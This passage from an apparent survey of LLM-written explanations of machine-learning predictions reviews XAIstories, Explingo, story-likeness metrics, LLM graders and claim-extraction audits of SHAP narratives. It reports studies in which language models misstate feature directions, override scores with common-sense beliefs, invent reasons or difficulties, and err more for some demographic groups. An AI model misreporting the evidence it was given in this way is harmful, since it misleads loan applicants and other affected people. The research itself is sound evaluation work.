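The simplest way to produce the text is to fill in a template. TalkToModel, a conversational system for questioning a model, published by Dylan Slack and colleagues in 2023, does this when it lists important features. For the loan applicant from the earlier sections, the template gives the prediction as good credit risk and adds that the credit amount "is the most important feature and has a positive influence on the prediction". Filling in a template adds no invented reasons, and the sign is correct as long as the program is. The wording can still mislead, because many readers would take "positive influence" to mean that the credit amount helped her, when its score of +0.13 pushed toward bad risk.

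Martens and colleagues built XAIstories with GPT-4, using a zero-shot prompt, which contains instructions but no sample narratives. They limited each story to eight sentences and asked for a summary at the end, partly because research on science communication suggests that both can make a narrative more persuasive. They printed the first story GPT-4 produced rather than choosing among several. One of these stories places a loan applicant "in their own house", although he is listed as renting in the data.

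Cedro and Martens reprint a later version of the prompt. It tells GPT-4.1 to present the features in order of importance, leave out the scores, and use "external knowledge" to suggest why each feature contributed in the direction it did. If a feature's effect has no simple explanation, GPT-4.1 should consider the context of the other features. The assumptions in these narratives are therefore intended. The last instruction also encourages claims about features acting together, which SHAP values for single features cannot support.

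Explingo, the system of Zytek and colleagues, adds examples and a grader. The user writes about three to five short narratives in the style they want, and the program puts some of them in the prompt. GPT-4o then grades each new narrative on three criteria, and a formula grades its length:

- **Accuracy:** whether the values, scores and directions in the text match the explanation.
- **Completeness:** whether the text includes every feature with its value and direction.
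- **Fluency:** how closely the style matches the user's examples.
- **Conciseness:** the number of words per feature.

The program can also generate further examples and keep only those that earn full marks for the first three criteria and nearly full marks for conciseness. If a finished narrative scores too low, the system can show the user an ordinary chart instead. Zytek and colleagues report these average marks, each out of 4:

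| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| Five written by hand | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
| One by hand, three generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

Examples improved the style and made the narratives less accurate. Some of the gain in style is automatic, since fluency here means similarity to the examples and GPT-4o cannot imitate examples it has not seen. It is harder to judge how much accuracy fell. The accuracy marks that Zytek and colleagues list for each of their nine datasets in the best settings average about 3.2, not the overall figure of 3.80, which may leave some datasets out.

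The grader also made mistakes. It agreed with human accuracy labels on 48 of 50 test narratives, but Zytek and colleagues had adjusted its instructions using those same 50. It did worse on new material. It gave zero for accuracy to the narratives with phrases like "large metadata size", perhaps because it had no averages either. It also rejected a sentence that correctly said a mushroom's lack of odour and broad gills made it more likely to be poisonous, even though both scores pointed that way. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o's safety training made it cautious. GPT-4o may also have checked the sentence against general information about mushrooms instead of the scores, since a sample narrative from the same dataset treats a missing odour as reassuring.

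When tested with three examples in its prompt, Mistral-7B, a much smaller language model, earned 3.91 for fluency and 3.81 for conciseness but only 0.98 for accuracy. So roughly three quarters of its narratives had the right style and length but misreported the scores. Later systems respond to such errors by sending the text back to the writer with corrections. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) introduced automatic measures of how well a narrative matches its scores.

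Lukassen and colleagues designed their prompt for lay users with no background in statistics. The text should explain why the model made the forecast and how much confidence the forecast deserves, so the prompt includes the model's typical error as well as the average prediction. In one variant, the language model takes the role of a data scientist who is also an "approachable teacher". Compared with the plain prompt, this variant slightly raised the marks for relevance to lay users, from 4.36 to 4.48 out of 5, and slightly lowered those for accuracy, from 4.70 to 4.58.

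### Rules for writing a story

Cedro and Martens turned the theory of narrative into four rules, which they add to the end of a prompt:

1. Give the text a beginning, a middle and an end, and use connecting words so that readers can see each event in the light of the others.
2. Identify the cause-effect mechanisms behind the prediction.
3. Write fluently and avoid repetitive, list-like structures.
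4. Use a varied vocabulary, with active verbs for how features influence the prediction.

None of the rules requires the text to match the scores. The second rule requires a mechanism, but SHAP values do not contain one, so the writer has to supply it from general knowledge.

Cedro and Martens printed texts from several methods for the same loan applicant. Her age, 22, had a score of −0.12, which pushed toward good risk:

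| Method | Wording about her age | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| TalkToModel template | "has a negative influence on the prediction" | Right, but easy to misread |
| Explingo | listed among features that "decrease the predicted value" | Right, but easy to misread |
| Explingo without examples | "contributed to a higher risk classification" | Wrong |
| Explingo without examples, plus the four rules | "slightly reduced the risk" | Right |
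| XAIstories | "did not outweigh the positive signals" | Wrong |
| XAIstories plus the four rules | "could have signaled less financial experience" | Wrong |

The text in the fourth row gets her age right but presents renting as a reason for higher risk, although its score was −0.04. It ends with the claim that the credit amount pushed the prediction toward higher risk, but the model predicted good risk. All four of the freer texts reverse at least one direction, while the two list-like texts reverse none.

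The XAIstories text presents the credit amount as a point in the applicant's favour and her age as a drawback. GPT-4.1 may have read a positive score as support for the predicted class, a misreading that the template also makes easy. If so, stating in the prompt that positive scores mean bad risk might prevent it. One applicant is not enough to estimate how often such errors occur.

### Measuring how story-like a text is

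Cedro and Martens wanted to check automatically whether a text is a description or a narrative. Most of their measures use perplexity, which expresses how well a language model predicts a text. The language model, here Llama 3.1 8B, reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities)

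If every token had a probability of 1/5, the perplexity would be 5, as though the language model were choosing among five equally likely tokens each time. Researchers often take low perplexity as a sign of fluent writing, but repetition also lowers it, because after "the second most important feature is", the start of the next sentence is easy to predict. The applicant's description has a perplexity of 4.65, and her narrative has a perplexity of 15.10.

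The Continuous Structure Rate measures how much the order of the sentences matters:

Continuous Structure Rate = (perplexity after shuffling − original perplexity) / original perplexity

Shuffling the narrative's sentences raised its perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89, or 52%. Shuffling the description's sentences raised its perplexity from 4.65 to 6.49, or 40%. Cedro and Martens conclude that sentence order carries more meaning in the narrative. That seems right for the text, since "Building on that shift" makes little sense as an opening. But the phrase also makes a claim about the model's process that the SHAP values cannot support. A writer can therefore raise this percentage increase by inventing a sequence for a model that has none.

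The cause-effect measure has two ingredients. One is the share of words that are cause-effect markers, from a list of 19 such as "because", "therefore" and "as a result". The other, r, describes how perplexity falls as the text goes on. For the narrative, perplexity was 117.86 after the first sentence, 30.26 after the second and 15.10 after the last. Cedro and Martens fit a curve to these figures:

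perplexity after x sentences = A × rˣ + C

Here C is the level at which the curve flattens out, A sets how far it falls, and r, between 0 and 1, sets how fast. A smaller r means a faster fall. They then calculate:

cause-effect measure = r / (share of cause-effect markers)²

Lower values count as more story-like. The narrative has an r of 0.15 and a marker share of 0.026, which gives about 223. The description has no markers, so calculating its value would mean dividing by zero, and Cedro and Martens take this as a sign that it offers no causal account. They mention only one marker in the narrative, "as a result", but a share of 0.026 fits three. The other two are "therefore" and "in turn", which only introduces the next features on the list.

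Counting phrases such as "as a result" does not test whether one thing caused another. Because the formula squares the share, adding a fourth marker anywhere in the narrative would improve its result by about 40% if r stayed the same, even if the marker introduced a false statement.

Cedro and Martens make a similar criticism of older measures. They wrote a deliberately meaningless text with sentences such as "the outcome is what it is, because the model made a prediction", and compared it with the applicant's narrative:

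| Standard measure | Narrative | Meaningless text |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15.10 | 17.37 |
| Share of word pairs that are distinct | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Share of words that are distinct | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Share of words that are verbs | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Share of words that are connectives | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The meaningless text is ahead on three of the five measures and close behind on the other two. Cedro and Martens use this to argue for their new measures but do not publish the text's scores on them. For the cause-effect measure, the text has seven markers in 64 words, a share of 0.109. Since r is below 1, its score must be below 84, which is much better than the narrative's 223, so the new measure has the same weakness it was meant to correct.

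The other five new measures reward varied wording, verbs and connectives in similar ways. Cedro and Martens applied all seven to explanations for six datasets, with 30 predictions from each. TalkToModel puts its whole explanation into one sentence, which leaves nothing to shuffle, so they also made a version with one sentence per feature. They report that the new measures separate templates from narratives more reliably than the old ones do, but their results include many exceptions:

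- On Compas, a dataset about criminal reoffending, the Continuous Structure Rate was 0.15 for the multi-sentence template and 0.13 for XAIstories.
- On a dataset about strokes, the template was again ahead, with 0.24 against 0.22.
- On the measure that uses connectives, the template came out as the most story-like method on four of the six datasets.

The tests found a statistically significant difference between the multi-sentence template and XAIstories on only one of the seven measures, which was neither of the two described above. The clearest differences involved the original TalkToModel, which automatically tied for last place on six measures because those measures need more than one sentence. With six datasets and seven methods, the tests could detect only large differences, so the measures may work better than these results suggest.

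Adding the four rules made no significant difference to XAIstories, whose prompt already asked for a story. Cedro and Martens did not compare the measures with readers' judgments, which they name as a limitation.

### Language models as graders

Unlike a count of connectives, a language model can at least respond to the meaning of a text. Lukassen and colleagues used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 to grade 660 explanations of electricity forecasts. They varied the forecasting model, the attribution method (SHAP, LIME or none), the language model that wrote the text, and the style of prompt. Each explanation could have up to six bullet points and 200 words, so the study covers annotated lists as much as stories.

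The graders marked each text from 1 to 5 on four criteria. To get finer marks, Lukassen and colleagues weighted each possible mark by the probability that the grader gave it. A grader that put 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5 would thus produce a 4.4. These are the averages of the two graders:

| Condition | Accuracy | Lay relevance | Expert relevance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With LIME scores | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
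| With SHAP scores | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| Without scores | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 4.71 | 4.72 | 4.45 | 4.78 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 4.73 | 4.20 | 3.95 | 4.28 |
| Written by Llama-3-8B | 4.18 | 4.05 | 3.39 | 3.99 |

The choice of writer explained the most variation in marks, between 20% and 50% depending on the criterion. Attribution scores made a significant difference only to expert relevance, where they explained 2% of the variation. DeepSeek-R1's lead may be overstated, because it was also one of the two graders and language models tend to give their own writing higher marks. Averaging its marks with GPT-4's reduces this bias but does not remove it.

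The grades do not show that attributions add nothing to an explanation's faithfulness. Graders were told to judge accuracy only on the information in the prompt, and not to lower the mark for information that the prompt did not contain. A text written without scores can therefore earn full marks by correctly repeating the forecast, last week's consumption and the model's typical error, even though its writer had no evidence about which features had moved the forecast. Marks for lay relevance were also the same with and without scores, although the first question there was whether the text helps the reader understand why the model made the prediction. The graders evidently could not tell an informed reason from a reasonable guess, or did not lower the mark for guessing.

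SARIMAX is a classical statistical model whose coefficients an expert can read directly. Its prompt included the full statistical summary, so the writer had more direct information about how the forecast was produced than for the other models. Yet among explanations written without attribution scores, those for SARIMAX received the lowest average marks. They scored lower on lay relevance and helpfulness, but about the same on accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that the coefficients are harder to put into everyday language. Their data come from a single household and three test weeks, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

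Prompt style also affected accuracy. Adding four examples lowered the score from 4.70 to 4.33, which fits the results from Explingo. Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that step-by-step prompts make explanations worse, but their averages do not show this clearly. They left DeepSeek-R1 out of the step-by-step tests because it reasons that way anyway. GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B averaged about 4.10 across all prompts, compared with 4.17 for step-by-step prompts without examples and 4.01 for those with examples.

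### Can a grader recognise faithfulness?

In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including faithfulness, or how closely each explanation reflects "the real reasoning of the ML model". The explanations were the outputs of SHAP, LIME and three other methods, not narratives. GPT-5.4 received the explanation, the name of the method, a description of the task and, for explanations of single cases, the prediction and some of the feature values. It could not run the ML model or look inside it.

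For SHAP and LIME, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the faithfulness ratings with a perturbation measure. They removed features from the input one after another, starting with the one the explanation ranked highest, and recorded how the model's output changed. If the ranking is good, the output should change most at the start. The correlation between this measure and the ratings was weak (−0.13), and almost exactly zero for classification models. This does not prove the ratings wrong, because the perturbation measure is also flawed. Removing features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. But the result gives no support for treating the ratings as measurements of faithfulness.

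The ratings did correlate with stability (how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly), at 0.66 to 0.75. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues point out that this may only reflect a difference between the two methods, since SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. Across all five methods, the choice of method accounted for 87% of the variation in rated faithfulness. Because the prompt named the method, GPT-5.4 could have been rating the method's reputation rather than the explanation. Repeating the ratings with the names removed would test this.

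Other factors that seem unrelated to faithfulness affected the ratings. Adding a plot to the text raised the ratings on all eight qualities, although plotting the same scores does not make them more accurate. The ratings also changed with the role GPT-5.4 was told to take. It gave the same explanations higher marks for faithfulness as a manager than as a data scientist.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also asked 48 people to rate six explanations of the predictions that two different models made about the same telephone customer. For the four text-only explanations, the average human and GPT-5.4 ratings had a correlation of 0.69 across all eight qualities. The correlation for faithfulness alone was 0.80, but it was calculated from only four explanations. Like GPT-5.4, the participants had no access to the models, so their agreement with it is evidence about which explanations look faithful.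 A language model might therefore replace a survey on plausibility, at least for estimating average ratings across many readers.

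## Checking narratives against the scores they were written from

Raters who can see the scores can check a text's claims against them instead of judging how faithful it looks, but people do this unreliably. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) showed 20 people pairs of answers to users' questions about a loan or diabetes prediction, one from a template and one from an OpenAI language model. The raters also saw the technical explanation behind both answers and were told to treat anything beyond it as incorrect, however plausible. AI experts rated the language model's answers as less factually correct than the template answers, while lay raters rated them as more correct.

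Raters also disagreed within each group. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. For factual correctness, it was 0.02 among the experts and 0.04 among the lay raters, even though Feustel and colleagues calculated it from the three most consistent raters in each group. For the five answers based on SHAP values, it was higher but still low, at 0.30 among the experts and 0.13 among the lay raters.

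### Extracting the claims

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated the comparison. In their method, GPT-4o reads the narrative and a list of the model's features, but not the scores. For each feature it finds in the text, it records:

- **Rank:** the feature's place in the order of importance that the text implies.
- **Sign:** whether the text presents the feature as raising or lowering the predicted probability.
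- **Value:** the feature's value, if the text gives one.
- **Assumption:** the reason the text gives for the feature's effect, in one sentence.

A simple program then compares the ranks, signs and values with the score table. It calculates the same fraction for each of the three:

agreement = entries that match the table / features in the text for which GPT-4o found an entry

Suppose a narrative covers four features, gives the right direction for three and gives no direction for the fourth. Its sign agreement is 3/3, or 1. If it also swaps the second and third most important features, both have the wrong rank, so its rank agreement is 2/4. Leaving out a feature or a value doesn't lower agreement, so some later studies measure omissions separately.

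To test the extraction, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the scores among the features before GPT-4o wrote 60 narratives, so that the texts would contradict the real tables. The method found errors in all 60. It also flagged eight of another 60 narratives, which team members had written from correct tables. Seven of the eight did contain mistakes, or wording too vague to determine a rank or sign, so there was one false alarm among 53 correct narratives.

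Catching the faulty texts was fairly easy, because shuffling usually puts several errors into a narrative and finding one was enough. The test does not show how often the method would miss a single reversed sign in an otherwise accurate text. Van den Bulck and colleagues provide better evidence on that. They used a different extractor, Grok 4.20, and checked its output by hand for 100 narratives, each covering about three main features. The output was completely correct for 94 narratives, and only one of the six errors concerned a sign.

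Simpler extraction methods are riskier. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), which presents a system for adapting narratives to different audiences, uses similar agreement measures but infers directions from scores quoted in the text or from wording such as "raises" and "negative contribution". Such words do not always show which outcome a feature favours.

### Results from 2024

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compared four language models with people from their own team, who followed the same instructions. Each wrote 60 narratives about football matches, students and loan applicants. The ranges show the lowest and highest results from four runs:

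| Writer | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Value agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.88–0.91 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mistral Large | 0.84–0.87 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–0.99 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.82–0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99–1.00 |
| People | 0.94–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.93–0.95 |

The 2024 language models reported signs about as accurately as people did, and GPT-4o was also close to people on rank. These results depended on detailed instructions. With a short prompt that contained the same data, rank agreement fell by 13 to 19 percentage points and sign agreement by 6 to 19.

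A language model could reach high sign agreement without taking the signs from the table. A writer who had never seen the scores could guess that scoring goals improves a football team's chances of an award, and would usually be right. To help separate reading from guessing, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ran another experiment in which they reversed the order of importance of the four features in each table and flipped every sign. They then had the language models write narratives from these false tables and compared the results with the original narratives.

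If the models had followed the reversed tables as closely as the ordinary ones, their signs would have matched the originals in no more than about 4% of cases. They matched in 29–31% of cases for GPT-4o, 31% for Llama 3 70B, 24–27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15–18% for Mistral Large. In those cases the models restored the original sign, contradicting the table in their prompt. Among the student narratives, this happened most often with the number of classes a student had failed. The reversed tables usually made past failures count in the student's favour, and the models often changed them back into a drawback.

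Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that the models relied on general knowledge when the prompt contradicted it. The 98% sign agreement therefore applies to tables that mostly fit common sense, and the error rate was several times higher for tables that did not. In this experiment, the sign the models restored was the one SHAP had calculated. In ordinary use, a surprising sign may well be the one SHAP calculated, and a model that reverses it removes the part of the explanation that would have told the reader something new.

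### An audit of the applicant's texts

The young loan applicant's case is surprising in this way because being 22 and renting both counted in her favour. Cedro and Martens print seven texts about her, based on the same scores as before, except that the loan's duration, also at −0.03, replaces its purpose. One of the seven repeats the wording of the TalkToModel template, with one sentence per feature, so it needs no separate check.

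To check the directions, a reader must know which outcome a plus sign favours. The prompts that Cedro and Martens print do not specify this, but their example narrative presents the credit amount's +0.13 as pushing toward bad risk. The five scores also add up to −0.09, which fits a prediction of good risk better if minus means good.

The other six all mention the features in the right order, and the values they give for her loan, age and housing are correct. The directions are much worse. In this table, "good" and "bad" mean that a text presents the feature as pushing toward good or bad risk:

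| Text | Credit amount | Age | Housing | Duration | Sex | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | bad | good | good | good | good | |
| TalkToModel template | bad | good | good | good | good | 5/5 |
| Explingo | bad | good | good | good | good | 5/5 |
| Explingo without examples | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad | 1/5 |
| Explingo without examples, plus the four rules | bad | good | bad | bad | good | 3/5 |
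| XAIstories | good | bad | bad | good | none | 1/4 |
| XAIstories plus the four rules | bad | bad | bad | bad | good | 2/5 |

Some entries require judgment. XAIstories contains many hedged claims, such as that renting "could sometimes be seen as a sign of less financial stability", and the table lists such hints as directions of effect. In the fourth text, the applicant's sex has "a small negative impact on the risk score", which literally means lower risk, though some readers would take it as bad news.

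The template gets full marks only if "a positive influence on the prediction" means a higher predicted chance of bad risk. If a reader takes the phrase to mean support for the announced prediction, which is good credit risk, all five directions are wrong.

A keyword check would also go wrong on the third text. It describes renting, duration and sex as having "smaller negative impacts", which seems to match the minus signs, but the same sentence says they made her more likely to be a bad risk. The text never mentions that the model classified her as a good risk.

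XAIstories presents the credit amount as reassuring, suggesting that it "may signal confidence in repayment ability". It also says that being female "did not significantly sway the prediction", although the applicant's sex had the same score as the loan's duration, which the text discusses at some length. Because the statement about sex gives no direction, the agreement formula leaves it out.

Common sense could explain why all four of the freer texts treat renting as a risk. It doesn't explain as well why the credit amount is described as reassuring, because most people would consider a larger loan riskier. A misread plus sign explains that better, since if plus meant good risk, the XAIstories text would have three of its four directions right instead of one.

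Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by specifying in their prompt which outcome the scores refer to. GPT-4o's average sign agreement on their German credit narratives was 1.00. They used a different writer, random forest and set of applicants, so the comparison does not prove that a clearer prompt would have fixed these texts, but the change is easy to try.

### An error despite clear instructions

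Spelling out the directions does not always work. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit-scoring system that combines SHAP and LIME scores and passes the four most important features to a language model to write the explanation. They used Phi-2, a very small Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. The prompt states in words whether each feature increases or decreases risk.

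Pratama and Tseng audited its explanation for a 34-year-old tenant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The system predicted a 94% chance of default. They checked three things:

- **Membership:** whether the prompt had listed every feature that the text names as a driver of the prediction.
- **Direction:** whether the text gives each feature the same direction as its score.
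- **Coverage:** whether the text names the most important feature.

The text failed all three checks. It attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income, housing and venture plans. The scores for age, income and venture plans were negative, which indicates lower risk, so the text gave the right direction only for housing. Age was not among the four features in the prompt. The text also left out the loan amount, whose score of +0.33 was roughly three times the next largest.

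Pratama and Tseng think that Phi-2's general beliefs about borrowers overrode the scores, much as in the reversed-table experiment. They also point out that the sign for income varied between applicants, with the more common sign appearing in only 53% of the cases they explained. This is a weaker explanation because the prompt gave the direction for this applicant. The prompt also listed the features that mattered most across all applicants, without directions. Income was on those lists, and Phi-2 may have taken it from there.

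The paper documents one case and does not estimate a failure rate. The case shows that a restrictive prompt and deterministic output are not always enough, but larger models might handle the same prompt without trouble.

### How often stronger models fail, and for whom

Van den Bulck and colleagues provide failure rates for larger models. They generated narratives for 400 people with unfavourable predictions, 100 from each of four datasets. Each prediction led to a decision, in most cases a hypothetical one: no credit, no promotion, compulsory extra classes or rejection from law school. The narratives had to explain the three features with the largest SHAP values. These are the shares of correct statements, in per cent, when the prompt included personal characteristics such as sex and age:

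| Writer | Sign | Rank | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 99.8 |
| Mistral Large | 89.7 | 80.5 | 95.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2 | 72.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2 | 72.5 | 95.5 |

In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models made this error on 51% to 59% of all helpful features, compared with 3% for Claude.

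Many of these features sound bad. In the German credit data, for example, having no checking account or a "critical" credit history counted in an applicant's favour. GPT-4o-mini never described these features correctly, or the similar feature of having no known savings. Claude and GPT-4.1 got them right 80% to 94% of the time. These conflicts between scores and common sense occurred in real scores, whereas those in the reversed-table experiment were created artificially.

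Errors also arose when the main features did not seem to support the decision. For a third of the students, all three of the largest scores pointed toward passing. The narratives from Ministral and Mistral Large then included invented difficulties, such as past "challenges" for students who had never failed a class. Van den Bulck and colleagues had set the threshold for extra classes very low, at a 10% predicted chance of failing, to obtain enough cases. An accurate narrative could have explained that the student was likely to pass but still had a predicted chance of failing above the threshold. Such cases would be rarer with a higher threshold, so the error rates for students may overstate those in ordinary use.

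Errors were more common for some groups than others. As described earlier, GPT-4o-mini nearly always reversed the effect of having one to five years of work experience. In the Saudi employee data, 53% of the women but only 26% of the men were in that range. As a result, the narratives gave the most important feature the right direction for 37% of women and 70% of men. They did so for 34% of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% of older employees.

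When the researchers relabelled young employees as older and changed nothing else, the share of correct signs stayed about the same, at 32%, so the cause was not a direct reaction to these personal characteristics. Hiding the characteristics from GPT-4o-mini did not solve the problem either. The model then replaced more employees' actual data with values that were common among people with favourable decisions, and the share of correct values in women's narratives fell from 95.6% to 84.2%.

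Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 significant disparities in the accuracy of signs, ranks and values, none of them in narratives by the better models, Claude and GPT-4.1. Claude's narratives still differed by race. About 38% of those for non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of those for white applicants, included a statement that characteristics such as race had played no part in the decision. The statement was true, but it used part of the 250-word limit. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race, and 28% when it did not. Checks of rank, sign and value agreement would not detect this difference, because they do not count omitted features as errors.

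### Sending errors back to the writer

A system can also use the comparison to repair a text before anyone reads it. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens tested several ways of doing this on 100 narratives from five datasets. A language model extracts the ranks, signs and values, and a program lists the mismatches. The writer then revises the text, and the cycle repeats.

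In the simplest version, the writer learns only which feature has an error and whether it concerns rank, sign or value. Other versions add a critic that supplies the right answer, worded either by a fixed program or by a language model. Some also include an agent that suggests how to make the text more coherent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the number of narratives with at least one detected error changed as follows:

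| Feedback to the writer | At the start | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error flags only | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Corrections from a fixed program | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Corrections from a language model | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Corrections from a fixed program, plus coherence advice | 30 | 22 | 25 |
| Corrections from a language model, plus coherence advice | 30 | 20 | 28 |

The best setting, which used no critic, cut the number of faulty narratives by 90%. Sign agreement rose from 0.958 to 1.000, so the writer followed even scores that contradicted common sense once an error was flagged. One of the original narratives had described a student's lack of family support as a drawback, although its score was positive.

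Surprisingly, the writer did better without the corrections. When He and Martens examined the remaining texts, they found that some of the apparent errors were the extractor's mistakes. One narrative about a football match listed its features in the right order but used words such as "slightly" and "minor", which hardly differ in strength, so the extractor could not identify the ranks. The corrections focused on moving sentences, which did not help. Given only error flags, Claude rewrote the passage to call one feature "the second most impactful factor" and another "the fourth factor", and the extractor could then identify the ranks. After allowing for such cases, He and Martens consider the three versions without coherence advice about equally good.

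Part of the improvement behind the 90% may come from texts that are easier for Claude to check, because Claude also extracted the claims for the final count. He and Martens did not look for errors in the texts that passed, relying instead on the earlier finding that the extractor missed none of the 60 faulty narratives, which was an easier test. The starting texts were also the worst of four sets from an older DeepSeek model, so there was more to repair.

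The coherence advice can make a narrative less accurate. To make the text flow, the agent might suggest grouping similar features, which disturbs the order of importance. It also sometimes proposed reversing a feature's effect so that it would make more sense. Phrases like "the fourth factor" make a narrative more accurate by making it more like the lists it was supposed to replace.

A lender could run the checks once and replace any text that fails, instead of revising it repeatedly. Pratama and Tseng recommend replacing it with a fixed template. This procedure would have blocked Phi-2's explanation, but the template would have to name the outcome, as in "raised the predicted risk of default", to avoid the confusion over "positive influence".

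### What agreement cannot check

The loan applicant's original narrative matches its score table, so it would get full marks for rank, sign and value. Changing its claim about what the model "starts by looking at" would not affect those marks, because the extractor does not collect process claims.

The extractor collects assumptions, but the table contains nothing to compare them with. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried perplexity instead, reasoning that a language model would assign lower probability to unreasonable statements. For Llama 3 8B, "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". When the researchers rewrote 47 assumptions to sound unreasonable, perplexity rose for 42 of them.

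The measure worked much worse on narratives from the reversed tables. Average perplexity rose for some writers and fell for others, probably because a language model that has to explain a strange effect generates a plausible-sounding reason for it. He and Martens also found the measure uninformative in a pilot and dropped it.

The scores also go unchecked. In Pratama and Tseng's system, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently, and LIME's top feature was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. The system averages the two sets of scores, so a narrative could match the average exactly and still give an order that neither method produced.

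A table can also be accurate about the model and leave out something the applicant needs to know. A previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 features in the SHAP scores. Pratama and Tseng attribute this to the lender's loan grade, which already reflects an applicant's credit history and ranked second. A narrative that followed the scores would discuss the grade and probably not mention the default reflected in it.

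Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that their measures assume a correct table. Their reversed tables show how much the measures depend on this assumption. A writer who followed a reversed table exactly would agree perfectly with the table in the prompt, but every direction of effect in the text would be the opposite of what SHAP calculated.

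## Changing the input to test self-explanations and attributions

To check whether attribution scores are right about a model, researchers have to change the input, run the model again and see whether it behaves as the scores imply. This is easy with language models because their input is text that anyone can edit. Language models can also explain their own answers, so researchers can test attribution scores and self-explanations of the same answer in the same way.

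### Deleting the words that an explanation names

Suppose a language model reads the review "A slow but wonderful film" and gives a probability of 0.90 that it is positive. An explanation names the word or words that mattered most. Two measures test that claim:

comprehensiveness = probability for the full text − probability without the named words

sufficiency = probability for the full text − probability for the named words alone

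If the named words mattered, deleting them should lower the probability a lot, and keeping only them should lower it very little. A good explanation therefore has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. With invented figures:

| Named word | Probability without it | Probability for it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
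| film | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Here the two measures agree that "wonderful" is the better explanation, but they can also conflict. The three small models from the section on mathematics all gave feature A a SHAP value of 1/2. An explanation that names only A gets these results:

| Model | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A × B | 1 | 1 |
| (A + B)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Larger of A and B | 0 | 0 |

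A is necessary but not enough in the product model, and enough but not necessary in the model that outputs the larger feature, so the two measures together distinguish models that SHAP values cannot. A low comprehensiveness score does not prove an explanation wrong, because a feature can be enough for the output without being necessary. If a review calls a film both "wonderful" and "superb", deleting either word may change nothing because the other is still there.

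Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, applied these measures to ChatGPT. ChatGPT classified 100 sentences from film reviews and scored every word from −1 to 1, either before or after giving its answer. The researchers compared these scores with those from LIME and from occlusion, which deletes one word at a time and scores it by the change in the prediction.

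| Method | Comprehensiveness, scores first | Sufficiency, scores first | Comprehensiveness, answer first | Sufficiency, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT's own scores | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

ChatGPT's scores did about as well as LIME's and took almost no extra computation, whereas LIME needed an average of 183 altered sentences and about 20 minutes per explanation. Yet the three methods often disagreed about which words mattered.

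The tie is weak evidence that ChatGPT could identify the words it had used, because the test was too insensitive to separate good explanations from bad ones. Huang and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's probabilities, so they used the confidence it stated in its answer, which was usually a round number. ChatGPT stated 0.9 for "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" and still stated 0.8 when only "One of the, movies" remained. When ChatGPT gave its scores first, deleting a single word did not change its confidence for 83% of words. Another test ranks words by the effect of deleting each one. Occlusion should have done very well on it, because occlusion uses that same effect as its score, but its rank correlation was about zero because most of the effects were tied.

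ChatGPT also seemed to imitate how a person would fill in scores. In one trial, Huang and colleagues gave it sample explanations in which "great" had a score of 0.825, and it gave "great" the same score in the next review.

### When deletion produces strange text

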